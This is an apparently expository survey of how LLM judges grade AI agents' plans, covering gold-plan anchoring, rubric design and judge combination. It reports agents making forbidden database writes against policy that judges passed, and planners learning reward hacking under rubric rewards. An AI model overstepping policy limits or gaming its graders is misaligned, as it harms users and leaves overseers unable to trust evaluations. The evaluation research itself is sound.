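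Native scoring could have been wrong, so Im and a colleague labelled 120 episodes without seeing the gold answers or any evaluator's verdict. They assessed whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. Im weighted the results to represent all 2,160 episodes. On task correctness, native scoring agreed with the human labels 81.8% of the time, the boundary evaluator 76.6%, and the judge 58.4%. The judge wrongly passed 39.9% of episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%.

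In 11 of the 120 episodes, the agent made a forbidden write, meaning that it changed the database when it shouldn't have. In a typical case, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy doesn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely. The judge passed all 11 episodes, whether or not it was given the policy.

Long conversations had been shortened for the judge, so Im repeated the test with full transcripts and added two stronger models:

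| Evaluator | Agreement on task correctness | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 61.5% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 61.5% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 58.0% | 0 | 40 |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 0 | 2 |
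| Native scoring | 81.8% | 0 | 9 |

Missing information does not seem to be the whole problem, because giving the judges the policy made almost no difference to the two GPT-4.1 models. It made GPT-5.6 Sol stricter, but no better at telling good episodes from bad ones. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught all 11 forbidden writes, but it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes in which the annotators found nothing wrong.

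The boundary evaluator's perfect result on the 11 forbidden writes is guaranteed by definition. An episode counted as a forbidden write only if the gold answer called for no change and the agent made one, which is what this evaluator checks. A fairer test is the full set of 53 episodes in which people judged the agent's decision about changing the database to be wrong. Native scoring caught 40 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the boundary evaluator caught 24. The boundary evaluator misses cases where the agent was supposed to change something but changed the wrong thing.

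The human labels also have limits. Both annotators worked at the same organisation, and they agreed poorly on policy compliance (κ = 0.31), even after a meeting to align their criteria. No evaluator in the main comparison did better on that question than always predicting "compliant".

Im also used the four conditions to test whether checks during the episode could prevent forbidden writes. Without checks, forbidden writes occurred in 11.1% of episodes (19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop). The rate didn't fall significantly when a model verified each change beforehand, asked for corrections and blocked any change that still failed.

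One likely reason is that the verifier saw only part of the evidence. In one episode, it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The tool's output included the order's status at character 950, but the software had cut off the message at character 800. Shortening a tool list or a gold plan could mislead a plan judge in the same way.

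These results concern finished episodes, but a plan that omits a check raises the same difficulty, because the judge has to object to something that looks helpful and goes smoothly. A judge that reads only the plan has even less evidence that could contradict the plan, so it may well be at least as lenient.

### Errors in the gold plan

Sometimes the reference-free judge is right and the gold plan is wrong. In the WebArena map task, for example, the recorded steps never switch from walking back to driving. In Im's study, native scoring marked 9 of the 55 fully correct episodes as failures, and some of those may have been valid alternatives that the gold answer didn't allow for.

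References written by language models need particular care. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's reference answers to 40 maths and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning.

They also edited correct references to make them wrong. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' average κ was 0.21 with these references and 0.46 with no reference. References taken from unrelated questions gave 0.50, so a plausible but wrong reference did more harm than an irrelevant one. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found a similar effect in exam marking, where judges given a deliberately false solution gave some correct answers almost no marks.

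However, judges don't always follow a faulty reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Against the Reference* that judges often disregard a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. This helps when the reference is wrong, but the same judge may reject a correct gold plan because it follows an unusual company rule.

References can also be correct but incomplete. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), reference-based judging of 624 answers was too strict 66 times and too lenient only 5 times, mostly because the references left out acceptable answers. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch often required looking up the facts.

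This works better for single steps of a plan than for whole plans. Plan B's four matching steps are sensible, but the plan can still pay the customer twice because it lacks the fifth step. Plan A's mismatches are a reason to find out whether the claims tool does the check and, if so, to add plan A as a second gold plan.

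## When does showing the gold plan make a judge worse?

Even a gold plan with no errors can cause problems. In AgentJudgeBench, which Verma and colleagues at ServiceNow released in August 2026, two of the strongest judges agreed less with the benchmark's scoring program when they could see the gold plan. The drop was largest on easy tasks, where most plans were good. But the program computes its scores from the gold plan, so lower agreement with it doesn't always mean worse judging.

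### How AgentJudgeBench measures agreement

The benchmark has 3,808 synthetic tasks in six dependency shapes. Each task has an easy, a medium and a hard wording with the same gold plan. The harder wordings are less explicit about the numbers, parameters or tools involved. Five planners, from SmolLM3-3B to GPT-5.4, wrote the plans. Six judges graded each plan with and without the gold plan, which produced 321,648 pairs of verdicts.

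A program scores every plan from 0 to 1 on four criteria:

- Tool selection: does the plan call the gold plan's tools and no others?
- Parameter structure: do the calls use the right parameter names? The values don't count.
- Sequence: does each call match the gold call in the same position?
- Query coverage: does the plan deal with every part of the request? An extra call can lower this score too.

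The judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1 on the same criteria. Its alignment on a plan is the average closeness of the two sets of scores:

alignment = average of (1 − |judge's score − program's score|)

In the bank example, the planner swapped two independent checks. The program scored the plan 1, 1, 0.33 and 1, while QwQ-32B gave it full marks, so the alignment is (1 + 1 + 0.33 + 1) / 4 = 83.3%. QwQ-32B loses almost 17 points for accepting a harmless swap. The judge is prompted to assess whether the order is logical, which the program doesn't measure.

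### Where the gold plan helped and where it hurt

The table shows how many points alignment changed when the judge saw the gold plan, averaged over all five planners:

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +1.7 | +2.4 | +4.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +1.0 | +2.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −3.1 | −1.3 | +3.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.5 | −2.2 | +1.1 |
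| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −5.6 | −4.5 | −0.7 |

On easy tasks, four of the six judges did worse with the gold plan than without it. Every judge benefited more from it on hard tasks, where the planners made more mistakes that it could reveal.

Verma and colleagues report overall drops of 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures match the averages for the four open-weight planners. If GPT-5.4's own plans are included, the drops are 1.2 and 3.6.

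Nearly all of Gemini's loss came from step order, where its alignment fell from 80.4% to 64.2%. Its other three scores moved by at most a point. GPT-5.4 also lost 8 points on order but gained 3 on coverage. GPT-OSS-20B instead gained 7 points on order and lost 11 on tool selection.

The judges also agreed less with one another when they saw the gold plan. They gave the same score 79.1% of the time with it (κ = 0.42), compared with 92.6% (κ = 0.56) without it.

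### The ceiling on hard tasks

Alignment fell by about 8 points from easy to hard tasks with the gold plan and by about 12 without it. The judges also had similar alignment on hard tasks without the gold plan. Verma and colleagues report 77–82% for four of the five planners, although their detailed results for the best four range from 76% to 85%. They conclude that task difficulty sets a ceiling on alignment that more capable judges can't exceed.

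There is a simpler explanation, which is that the judges gave nearly everything full marks. A judge that always does this has an alignment equal to the planner's average score from the program. The table compares this with the results on hard tasks without a gold plan:

| Planner | Full marks for every plan | Range of the six judges | Judges' average | Average with a default of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
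| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.5% | 83.3–84.6% | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.0% | 81.1–81.7% | 81.4% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9% | 78.4–81.2% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 75.9–79.0% | 77.2% | 81.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 65.5% | 69.0–73.3% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

A judge could have scored 84.5% on Llama 3.3 70B's plans without reading them, and the best real judges scored 84.6%. The judges detected some faults in the other planners' work, especially GPT-5.4's, but the ceiling mostly reflects how good the plans were. The effect of difficulty also mostly reflects plan quality, since a judge that always gave full marks would have scored about 13 points lower on hard tasks than on easy ones.

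The prompt encourages this by making full marks the default. The last column shows the results with a default of 0.5. Alignment barely changed for the three strongest planners, but it rose by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. That doesn't prove that the judges found more mistakes, because weak plans have lower correct scores, and a lower default is closer to those scores even if a judge misses the mistakes.

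*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate single responses from 1 to 10 with no reference, and the scores also bunched near the top. Responses preferred in earlier comparisons often scored above 8, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower. The paper's explanation is that most responses look strong when a judge sees them in isolation.

More reasoning didn't help in AgentJudgeBench, where turning QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points. Combining all six judges didn't help either. Averaging can't correct an error that every judge makes, such as giving a faulty plan full marks. Without the gold plan, the six-judge jury reached 79.5% on hard tasks, against 79.8% for GPT-5.4 alone. With the gold plan, it reached 82.5%, no better than the best single judge.

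### What went wrong with Gemini?

Verma and colleagues attribute Gemini's drop to anchoring, in which strong judges stick to the gold plan's order and penalise plans that get the same result in a different order. This probably happens, but it can't explain the drop by itself, because the program penalises those plans too.

In the bank example, a judge that gives the swapped steps a score of 1 for order is 0.67 away from the program's score of 0.33. If seeing the gold plan leads it to give 0.5 instead, the difference shrinks to 0.17. The judge's alignment goes up even though it has become less fair to a valid alternative.

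The team's three case studies show Gemini making the opposite mistake. In one, a user whose cloud bill is running above its normal rate asks whether it will exceed the budget, but the plan's first tool call needs a trend that no earlier step supplies. Gemini identified the missing input without the gold plan, but when shown the gold plan it gave full marks for order on the grounds that the two calls were independent. This looks like real harm, since the gold plan seems to have made the judge more lenient toward a plan that couldn't work as written.

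The other two cases are less convincing. In one, the user wants a growth rate for bacteria in cheese, then a safe storage temperature, then a shelf life, but the plan leaves out the shelf life. With the gold plan, Gemini gave it 1 for order, while the program gave it 0.67. But the steps it included may well have been in the right order, and a missing step is arguably a fault of coverage rather than order. Without the gold plan, Gemini gave 0.5, which is closer to the program's score, but its reason was that the plan repeated a call, and it didn't mention the missing step.

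In the third case, the plan runs three analyses of a power grid and the gold plan runs two. The program lowered the coverage score to 0.67 because of the extra analysis. Gemini gave 1 with the gold plan and 0.5 without it. Again, 1 is a defensible score, because an extra analysis doesn't leave any part of the question unanswered.

The team found 1,322 such cases among Gemini's verdicts on hard tasks. However, they selected only cases in which Gemini, after seeing the gold plan, gave a higher score than the program did, so they couldn't have found plans where Gemini's only error was grading too harshly.

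On easy tasks, harshness must have been the bigger problem. The program gave Llama 3.3 70B's easy plans an average of 96.1%, so a judge could score them too high by at most 3.9 points on average. With the gold plan, Gemini's scores differed from the program's by 9.5 points on average, so at least 5.6 of those points must come from scores that were lower than the program's.

Gemini must therefore have marked down many plans that the program mostly or entirely accepted. Punishing valid alternatives doesn't explain that, and neither do the case studies.

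### The wrong-reference control

To test for anchoring more directly, the team replaced the gold plan with one from a different task of the same dependency shape. They did this for two judges on Llama 3.3 70B's plans. The table shows the judges' alignment:

| Judge | Difficulty | No gold plan | Right gold plan, main results | Right gold plan, control experiment | Wrong gold plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
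| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | 95.7% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| | Medium | 92.1% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| | Hard | 84.6% | 82.2% | 78.9% | 78.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Easy | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |
| | Medium | 92.0% | 93.6% | 92.3% | 92.0% |
| | Hard | 84.4% | 87.5% | 84.6% | 84.6% |

The two columns for the right gold plan should match, but on hard tasks they differ by about 3 points for both judges. That is too much to be sampling noise, and the appendix on the control experiment doesn't explain it. The difference matters because Verma and colleagues say that Gemini did equally well with the right and the wrong gold plan, which is true on hard tasks only if we use the control experiment's figures.

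Comparing the wrong gold plan with no gold plan avoids this problem. QwQ-32B did about as well with the wrong plan as with none, so it seems to have ignored the plan. Gemini did 3 to 6 points worse with the wrong plan.

Verma and colleagues conclude that Gemini anchors to any reference, whatever it contains. But if Gemini had graded plans by their resemblance to the reference, a gold plan from another task would have made nearly every plan look wrong, and Gemini's alignment would have fallen sharply. Gemini seems to have reacted to something that the correct gold plan and the one from another task had in common.

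Differences in the instructions may explain why the judge did worse with the gold plan. The team describes the two prompts as identical apart from the gold plan, but the published versions differ in other ways. For step order, the judge checks whether prerequisites come first when it has the gold plan, and whether analysis comes before recommendations when it doesn't. That change could explain why Gemini lost nearly all its alignment on step order when shown the gold plan. Running the gold-plan prompt with the plan left blank would show whether it does.

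*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from showing judges an earlier score. Eight judges graded 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, picked at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven judges gave lower scores on average in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score dropped by 0.71 points and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed.

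In closer tests of a few models, adding the earlier score and its accompanying details had a marked effect, but changing the number had comparatively little. As with Gemini, the presence of the information mattered more than its content. The study has the same weakness, because the prompt with the score also contained an attempt number. Still, anyone who has a judge grade successive versions of a plan is better off leaving out the earlier grades, since telling the judge to disregard them didn't reduce the overall effect.

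### References that are only slightly wrong

Changing one detail of a correct reference is a better test than showing a gold plan from another task, which is easy to dismiss. In *Judges Follow the Reference*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked judges to decide whether a single value in a tool call was right, such as the ID of a rental car. They took references that named the correct value and replaced it with a wrong one for the same parameter, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

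On two benchmarks with mistakes made by real models, all four judges followed the change. They accepted correct values less often, by 15 to 57 percentage points, and wrong values more often, by 20 to 58 points. Before the change, the judges scored a correct value above a wrong one 92% to nearly 100% of the time. Afterwards, they did so only 43% to 78% of the time, where chance is 50%.

The judges were misled less on a third benchmark, where the team had created the wrong values by rule. Their acceptance of these values rose by at most 20 points, perhaps because they were easier to recognise as wrong.

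This is much clearer evidence of anchoring than the AgentJudgeBench control, because only one value changed. However, it covers single values rather than whole plans, and the largest general-purpose judge had 27 billion parameters. The same study also gives developers a reason to keep using references, since all four judges improved on all three benchmarks when a separate model read the full history and wrote down the expected values.

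Judges don't always follow a wrong reference, and results from Lee and colleagues on factual questions suggest that they are more likely to follow a plausible one. In their test, a judge is scored as accurate when it follows the reference it is given, even if that reference is wrong. On science questions, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96% to 36% when the original reference was replaced with a random answer of the same type. With a plausible wrong answer, it fell only from 92% to 79%. GPT-5 followed both kinds of replacement almost as well as the original references.

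As in the study by Krumdick and colleagues, a believable error in a reference is probably more dangerous than an obvious one. If the shop's gold plan left out the chargeback check, a judge might well accept other plans that leave it out. A developer could test this by deleting one necessary step from some correct gold plans and counting how many verdicts change.

The prompt's instructions for using the reference should also matter. The prompt that worked best for Shi and colleagues asked which of two answers was more similar to the reference. For plans, that instruction tells the judge to anchor on the reference. Sun and colleagues' instruction to accept feasible departures from the reference seems safer.

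### Does the scoring program agree with people?

All the AgentJudgeBench results depend on a program that treats one gold plan as correct, and this program may be too strict. On easy tasks, it gave GPT-5.4's plans an average score of 82.0% and those of Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model, 89.3%. GPT-5.4 may have lost points for real mistakes or for good plans that differed from the gold ones.

When GPT-5.4 judged its own plans, it scored their order 0.17 higher than the program did. For other planners' plans, its order score was never more than 0.01 higher. Verma and colleagues treat this as possible favouritism, but a program that penalises valid orders could produce the same gap.

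The gold plans may also fit the hard wordings less well. Three models checked whether each gold plan in a sample of 198 tasks still suited the hard version of the request. All three judged the plan suitable for only 77% of the tasks.

Which prompt looks better also depends on what the judge is compared against. A detailed prompt with rules for each score raised one judge's alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a short, open-ended prompt. With a second judge and planner, it raised alignment by 3.9 points on easy tasks and 2.4 on medium ones but lowered it by 0.8 on hard ones. The detailed prompt also tells the judge to assume that the program is right, so some of the gain may come from learning to match the program's judgments.

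The team checked the program's scores against human judgment on 120 hard tasks. Annotators agreed with 92.7% of the scores overall, with agreement at 97.5% for order but only 82.5% for parameter structure. Most disagreements about parameter structure concerned extra parameters that the tool allowed but the gold plan didn't use.

These figures are probably too high. The annotators saw the program's score and the gold plan before saying whether they agreed, which may have anchored their judgments, the same problem the study describes. Only one person checked each task, so we also don't know how often two people would have agreed.

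Which judge ranked first depended on the scores used for comparison. On these 120 tasks, with the gold plan visible, QwQ-32B had the highest alignment with the program, at 82.9%, just ahead of GPT-OSS-120B at 82.2%. When the team replaced the disputed scores with the annotators' corrections, GPT-OSS-120B led with 79.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.5%, QwQ-32B at 74.3%, and Gemini in last place at 68.0%.

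But the corrections can't account for the whole change. The annotators disputed 35 of 480 scores, which could move a judge's alignment by at most 7.3 points, yet alignment fell by more than that for four judges and by 10.2 points for Gemini. Something else must differ between the two calculations. Until someone explains the difference, GPT-OSS-120B is the safer choice for grading with a gold plan, since it came first or second in both calculations.

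## Can a rubric take the place of a single gold plan?

When many plans would work, a rubric drawn from a gold plan is usually fairer than the gold plan itself, because the judge checks only the points any good plan should cover. For the broken blender, one item could be whether the plan rules out a chargeback before any money goes out. Plan B fails this item, and plan A passes if the judge knows what the claims tool does.

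Two studies from late 2025 grade research plans with rubrics. Their results support using rubrics to compare planners, but a judge's verdict on a single item is much less dependable. Rubrics also keep some of the choices made in the source solution.

### Turning a known plan into questions

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether text-message reminders reduce missed appointments, and another clinic has already published a good study of this. Here are three invented rubric items based on that study:

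| What the published study did | Too specific | Rubric item |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned 2,000 patients at random to get a reminder or not | Does the plan assign 2,000 patients at random? | Does the plan include a fair comparison with patients who get no reminder (e.g. random assignment)? |
| Counted cancellations on the day as missed appointments | Does the plan count cancellations on the day as missed? | Does the plan state how it will treat late cancellations? |
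| Left out patients without a mobile phone | Does the plan leave out patients without a mobile phone? | Does the plan deal with patients who can't receive text messages? |

Suppose a planner proposes to text everyone in alternate weeks, count only patients who neither come nor cancel, and telephone those without a mobile. This plan would match few steps of the published study but would pass all three rubric items.

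*Idea2Plan*, from October 2025, automates the process for machine-learning papers. A model turns each paper's abstract into a short research idea and the full text into a structured plan. It then writes yes/no questions about the introduction, literature, methods, experiments, and resources and ethics. The prompt tells the model not to write questions that require a term or method found in the plan but not in the idea. Questions about literature name a paper "or similar work", and examples in parentheses are optional. The prompt also shows how to fix bad questions, for instance by splitting a question about the effects of both model size and attack type into two.

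Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, add a filtering stage. Llama 4 Maverick finds up to three new insights in a paper. For each, it writes a research goal, 15 rubric items and a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4 then checks whether each item:

- tests an important feature of a good plan
- is something a plausible plan could fail
- is clear enough to grade
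- concerns the plan and not the results
- is challenging

It drops five items, partly to reduce overlap, and the best of the three candidates goes into the dataset.

Experts mostly approved of the rubrics. For *Idea2Plan*, eight researchers each chose one paper and rated its rubric, and every section averaged at least 4 out of 5. Goel and colleagues asked experts more directly whether a good plan needs each item, and they said yes for 84% of the items. So with a typical ten-item rubric, a good plan could lose marks for leaving out one or two items it doesn't need.

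### Can judges answer the questions reliably?

The *Idea2Plan* team built a test set called JudgeEval from 30 papers, with one generated plan for each. Two annotators answered every rubric question and agreed on 88.4% of them (κ = 0.768). A third settled the disagreements. The team then compared five judges with the final answers, treating "yes" as the positive label:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per plan |
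|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.937 | $0.17 |
| o4-mini | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.887 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.970 | 0.837 | $0.07 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.771 | 0.878 | 0.821 | $0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.744 | 0.911 | 0.819 | $0.07 |

All five were lenient, though the prompt told them to answer "yes" only if the plan clearly and explicitly covers the point. About a quarter of GPT-5-mini's "yes" answers were wrong. The main experiments used o4-mini, which was 89.6% accurate. The two annotators must have matched the final answers about 94% of the time on average, because whenever they disagreed, one of them was right by definition. That figure slightly overstates the annotators' accuracy, but o4-mini is clearly close to human performance on this task.

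The results of Goel and colleagues look very different. Three experts graded each pair of plans, one from the planner before training and one from after. The table compares the judges' verdicts on single rubric items with the experts' majority verdict. The last row is calculated from the study's other figures:

| Judge | Agreement, plans after training | κ | Agreement, plans before training | κ |
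|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 0.17 | 58.5% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.0% | 0.13 | 46.0% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 39.7% | 0.10 | 38.9% | 0.10 |
| Majority of the three | 45.0% | 0.14 | 46.1% | 0.16 |
| "Satisfied" for every item | about 84% | 0 | about 78% | 0 |

These judges were far stricter than the experts. They passed only 22% to 49% of the items that the experts passed. Of the items that a judge rejected, the experts had rejected only about a fifth to a third. This weakens one of the main arguments for rubrics, which is that they show where a plan failed.

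The two studies point in opposite directions mainly because they set different tasks. In *Idea2Plan*, the judge only decides whether the plan covers a point. In the study by Goel and colleagues, it also checks the relevant part of the plan against seven guidelines, and a single violation fails the item. The plan must:

- meet every condition in the item
- give specific details
- have no overlooked flaws
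- justify its choices
- avoid needless cost and effort
- raise no ethical problems
- be consistent with the rest of the plan

A judge that fails an item if it finds fault under any of seven guidelines will reject many items. If it had an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding fault under each guideline, it would fail 52% of flawless items.

The experts had the same guidelines and instructions to be strict, but they passed items that a plan addressed imperfectly. The low agreement therefore reflects two different standards, and we can't tell from the numbers which was closer to the truth.

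The three judges agreed moderately with one another on whether a plan satisfied an item (κ from 0.37 to 0.42). They agreed most on whether the plan met every condition in the item (0.57 to 0.63), and much less on whether it had a good rationale or any overlooked flaws (about 0.20 to 0.35). *Autorubric* (2026) found a similar split between two judges grading research reports, who disagreed on 28% of criteria about critical analysis but on only 14–15% of those about listing items or depth.

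On ethics, κ was below 0.26 even though the judges agreed on roughly 90% or more of the items. This is the kappa paradox again, because nearly every plan passes this guideline.

A team can raise agreement between an expert and a judge by revising the rubric, but it then needs to test the revised rubric on new plans. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?* (2026), an expert and a judge scored 60 experimental plans, and the team revised the rubric and prompt until the two agreed well. The reported agreement seems to come from the same 60 plans, so agreement on new plans would probably be lower.

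### How much of the source plan survives in the rubric?

One of the *Idea2Plan* rubrics comes from a paper on jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a language model past its safety training. The research idea is to measure how much less useful a model's answers become after a jailbreak, using "representative" attacks. The rubric has a separate question for each of seven kinds of attack, including translation and genetic algorithms, and these questions make up about half of the methods section. A plan with four well-chosen attacks would lose three marks, although the idea doesn't require all seven. Even a sample question in the team's prompt, presented as an improvement on a poor one, requires an attack based on fine-tuning.

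The literature questions depend even more on the source paper. In a later experiment with papers from 2026, GPT-5.5 satisfied 17.5% of these questions by itself and 40.5% with a coding agent and a tool for searching papers. When o4-mini was given the source paper and wrote a plan, it satisfied 89.4%. Part of that gap is a real weakness, since a planner should know the important earlier work. But "important" here largely means cited by the source paper, and another team could have built on different work.

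Access to the paper doesn't always help. On resources and ethics, o4-mini scored 51.7% with the paper, while GPT-5.5 scored 59.0% without it. The team notes elsewhere that papers often omit practical details such as computing time.

The reference solutions in the study by Goel and colleagues scored even lower. Llama 4 Maverick wrote them with access to both the paper and the rubric, but Claude Sonnet 4 found that they satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric items. The researchers attribute this to vague summaries that leave out important details. The strict seven-part test probably contributed too. A score of 30% under this system therefore doesn't mean that a plan lacks 70% of what it needs.

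This judge also saw the reference solution, so the method isn't purely rubric-based. The judge was told that an expert wrote the solution but that other valid approaches were acceptable. Hiding the solution from the judge during training lowered the resulting planner's score only from 21.7% to 20.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Rubric items can also be too close to the question. One research goal in the same dataset asks for a "fully automated" framework, and its first rubric item repeats that requirement. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) found that a model could infer 12% to 34% of the items in existing datasets from the question alone. Such items help catch plans that ignore an instruction, but a planner can also earn marks on them by paraphrasing the question.

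PaperGym cut the share to 3.7% by taking the question from a paper's goal and background and basing the rubric on a reference answer taken from the paper's method and experiments. But this probably makes the other problem worse. The less an item follows from the question, the more likely it is to reflect a choice that only the source's authors made. GPT-5.1 satisfied just 37% of the PaperGym items on methods, and that figure doesn't show how many of the failures were good alternatives.

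### Flaws that nobody listed

The clinic's plan could pass all three items and still do harm. For example, reminders that name the department could reveal a patient's condition to anyone who shares their phone. No item covers this, so the judge has no reason to take off marks.

General guidelines help somewhat. Goel and colleagues have the judge list the plan's weaknesses before it grades any items, and the guidelines "no ethical problems" and "no overlooked flaws" could both apply to the text messages. But the score counts only faults in parts of the plan that relate to a rubric item, so a harmful step that relates to none might not lower the score.

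*Into the Unknown* (2026) measured how much rubrics miss in finished research papers. Its rubrics were written before scientists read the AI-written papers to be graded. They covered about 97% of the major weaknesses the scientists found, but only 89% of their criticisms of quality and impact. The second figure fell to 75% when the team pooled all the criticisms, which gave more weight to papers with many. The rubrics therefore tended to miss a larger share of these criticisms in papers that drew more of them. A research plan gives reviewers less to criticise than a finished paper, so the figures may not apply exactly to plans.

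### Rubrics as training rewards

These gaps matter more when developers use a rubric to train a planner. In reinforcement learning, the planner writes several plans for a goal, a judge scores them, and training makes plans like the high-scoring ones more likely. If there is a way to score well without planning well, the planner tends to learn it, which is called reward hacking. In the clinic example, the planner could learn to add "we will account for patients without phones" to every plan without explaining how.

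Goel and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. They took several precautions:

- **Length limit:** a longer plan has more chances to mention what the rubric covers, so any plan over 750 words lost a full point, which is as much as it could earn.
- **Weaknesses first:** the judge had to list a plan's faults before grading, which made it stricter and brought it closer to stronger judges.
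- **A second judge:** Claude Sonnet 4, which played no part in the reward, graded plans from successive stages of training.

The planner's scores from its training judge kept rising, but after about 120 training steps the scores from Claude, the second judge, stopped following them. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which may have inflated the weaker judge's scores. The team therefore used the version from step 100. Even with the precautions, the training judge's ratings for efficiency in cost and effort rose while Claude's fell.

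In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two causes of this problem. They trained models to answer medical and scientific questions and used three stronger models to check the results.

One cause is a judge that gives credit wrongly. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly earned medical credits that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, that share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one of two required conditions, which is a good reason to put only one condition in each rubric item.

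The other cause is the rubric, which a better judge can't fix. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three checking models chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. Without it, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content.

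*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some rubric items at each training step, so the planner can't tailor its plans to a fixed list. This can't help with flaws that no item on the full list covers. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, which is closer to the source of the problem.

Training a planner to imitate the source solutions directly, the obvious alternative, has worked badly so far. When Goel and colleagues tried it with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the share of rubric items the model satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%, while training with rubric rewards raised it to 29.7%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, because the reference solutions were vague and the test used the same kind of rubric as the reward. *Idea2Plan* also reports lower scores after imitation, although most of that drop was in resources and ethics.

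### What experts thought of the trained planner

To find out whether the higher scores meant better plans, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts. They compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. Overall, they preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and gave it 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. The results varied by criterion:

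| Criterion | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Sound experiments | 72.5% |
| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that the rubric rewards improved the plans and didn't just teach the model to score well with a judge. The outcome is also much better than in the medical study by Mahmoud and colleagues. The length limit, the early stop and the guidelines against flaws may all have helped, but no experiment separates their effects. The weak result on feasibility fits Claude's warning during training that the plans were becoming less efficient.

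The experts often disagreed about which goals the trained model had handled better. All three preferred the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original model's for 2. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan for every goal, we would expect those counts to be about 34 and 3.

The experts judged only machine-learning plans, and the benefit may be smaller in other fields. After training on medical papers, the planner's rubric score, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 38.8% to 43.5%. But when Claude compared whole plans without the rubric, it chose the trained model's plan only 28.5% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 61% and 69% of the time. The judges' results therefore conflict on whether the medical plans improved, and no medical experts have compared them.

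## How are several judges combined into one grade?

The rule for combining judges can change the conclusion. For example, three judges compared Goel and colleagues' medical plans. By majority vote, training improved the plans. But on average the judges chose the trained planner's version only 53% of the time, which suggests almost no effect. Claude Sonnet 4 disagreed sharply with the other two judges, which neither result shows.

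Developers mostly combine judges in five ways. They reject malformed plans before grading the rest, give each criterion its own judge, run a reference-free and a reference-based judge side by side, take a panel's majority vote or average score, or call an arbiter when two judges disagree. Many systems use more than one of these.

### Rejecting malformed plans first

A structural gate checks whether a plan is well formed before any judge grades its content. A plan that fails gets the lowest grade or none. This saves money, and it keeps a judge from rewarding a fluent plan that software can't run.

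*Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate at IBM. Six models turned 29 requests, such as finding and closing certain network ports, into automation workflows, which are closer to finished programs than most of the plans discussed so far. A program checks that every building block exists, that the inputs have the right types and that the workflow follows the required format. Only workflows that pass go to a judge, which decides whether they do what the user asked. The team reports the two results separately because a well-formed workflow can still use the wrong building blocks.

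With the original system, 31.5% to 82.8% of workflows passed, depending on the model. When the team rebuilt the system to generate workflows in pieces, the same six models reached 74.1% to 97.8%. A gate's pass rate therefore depends on both the planner and the software around it.

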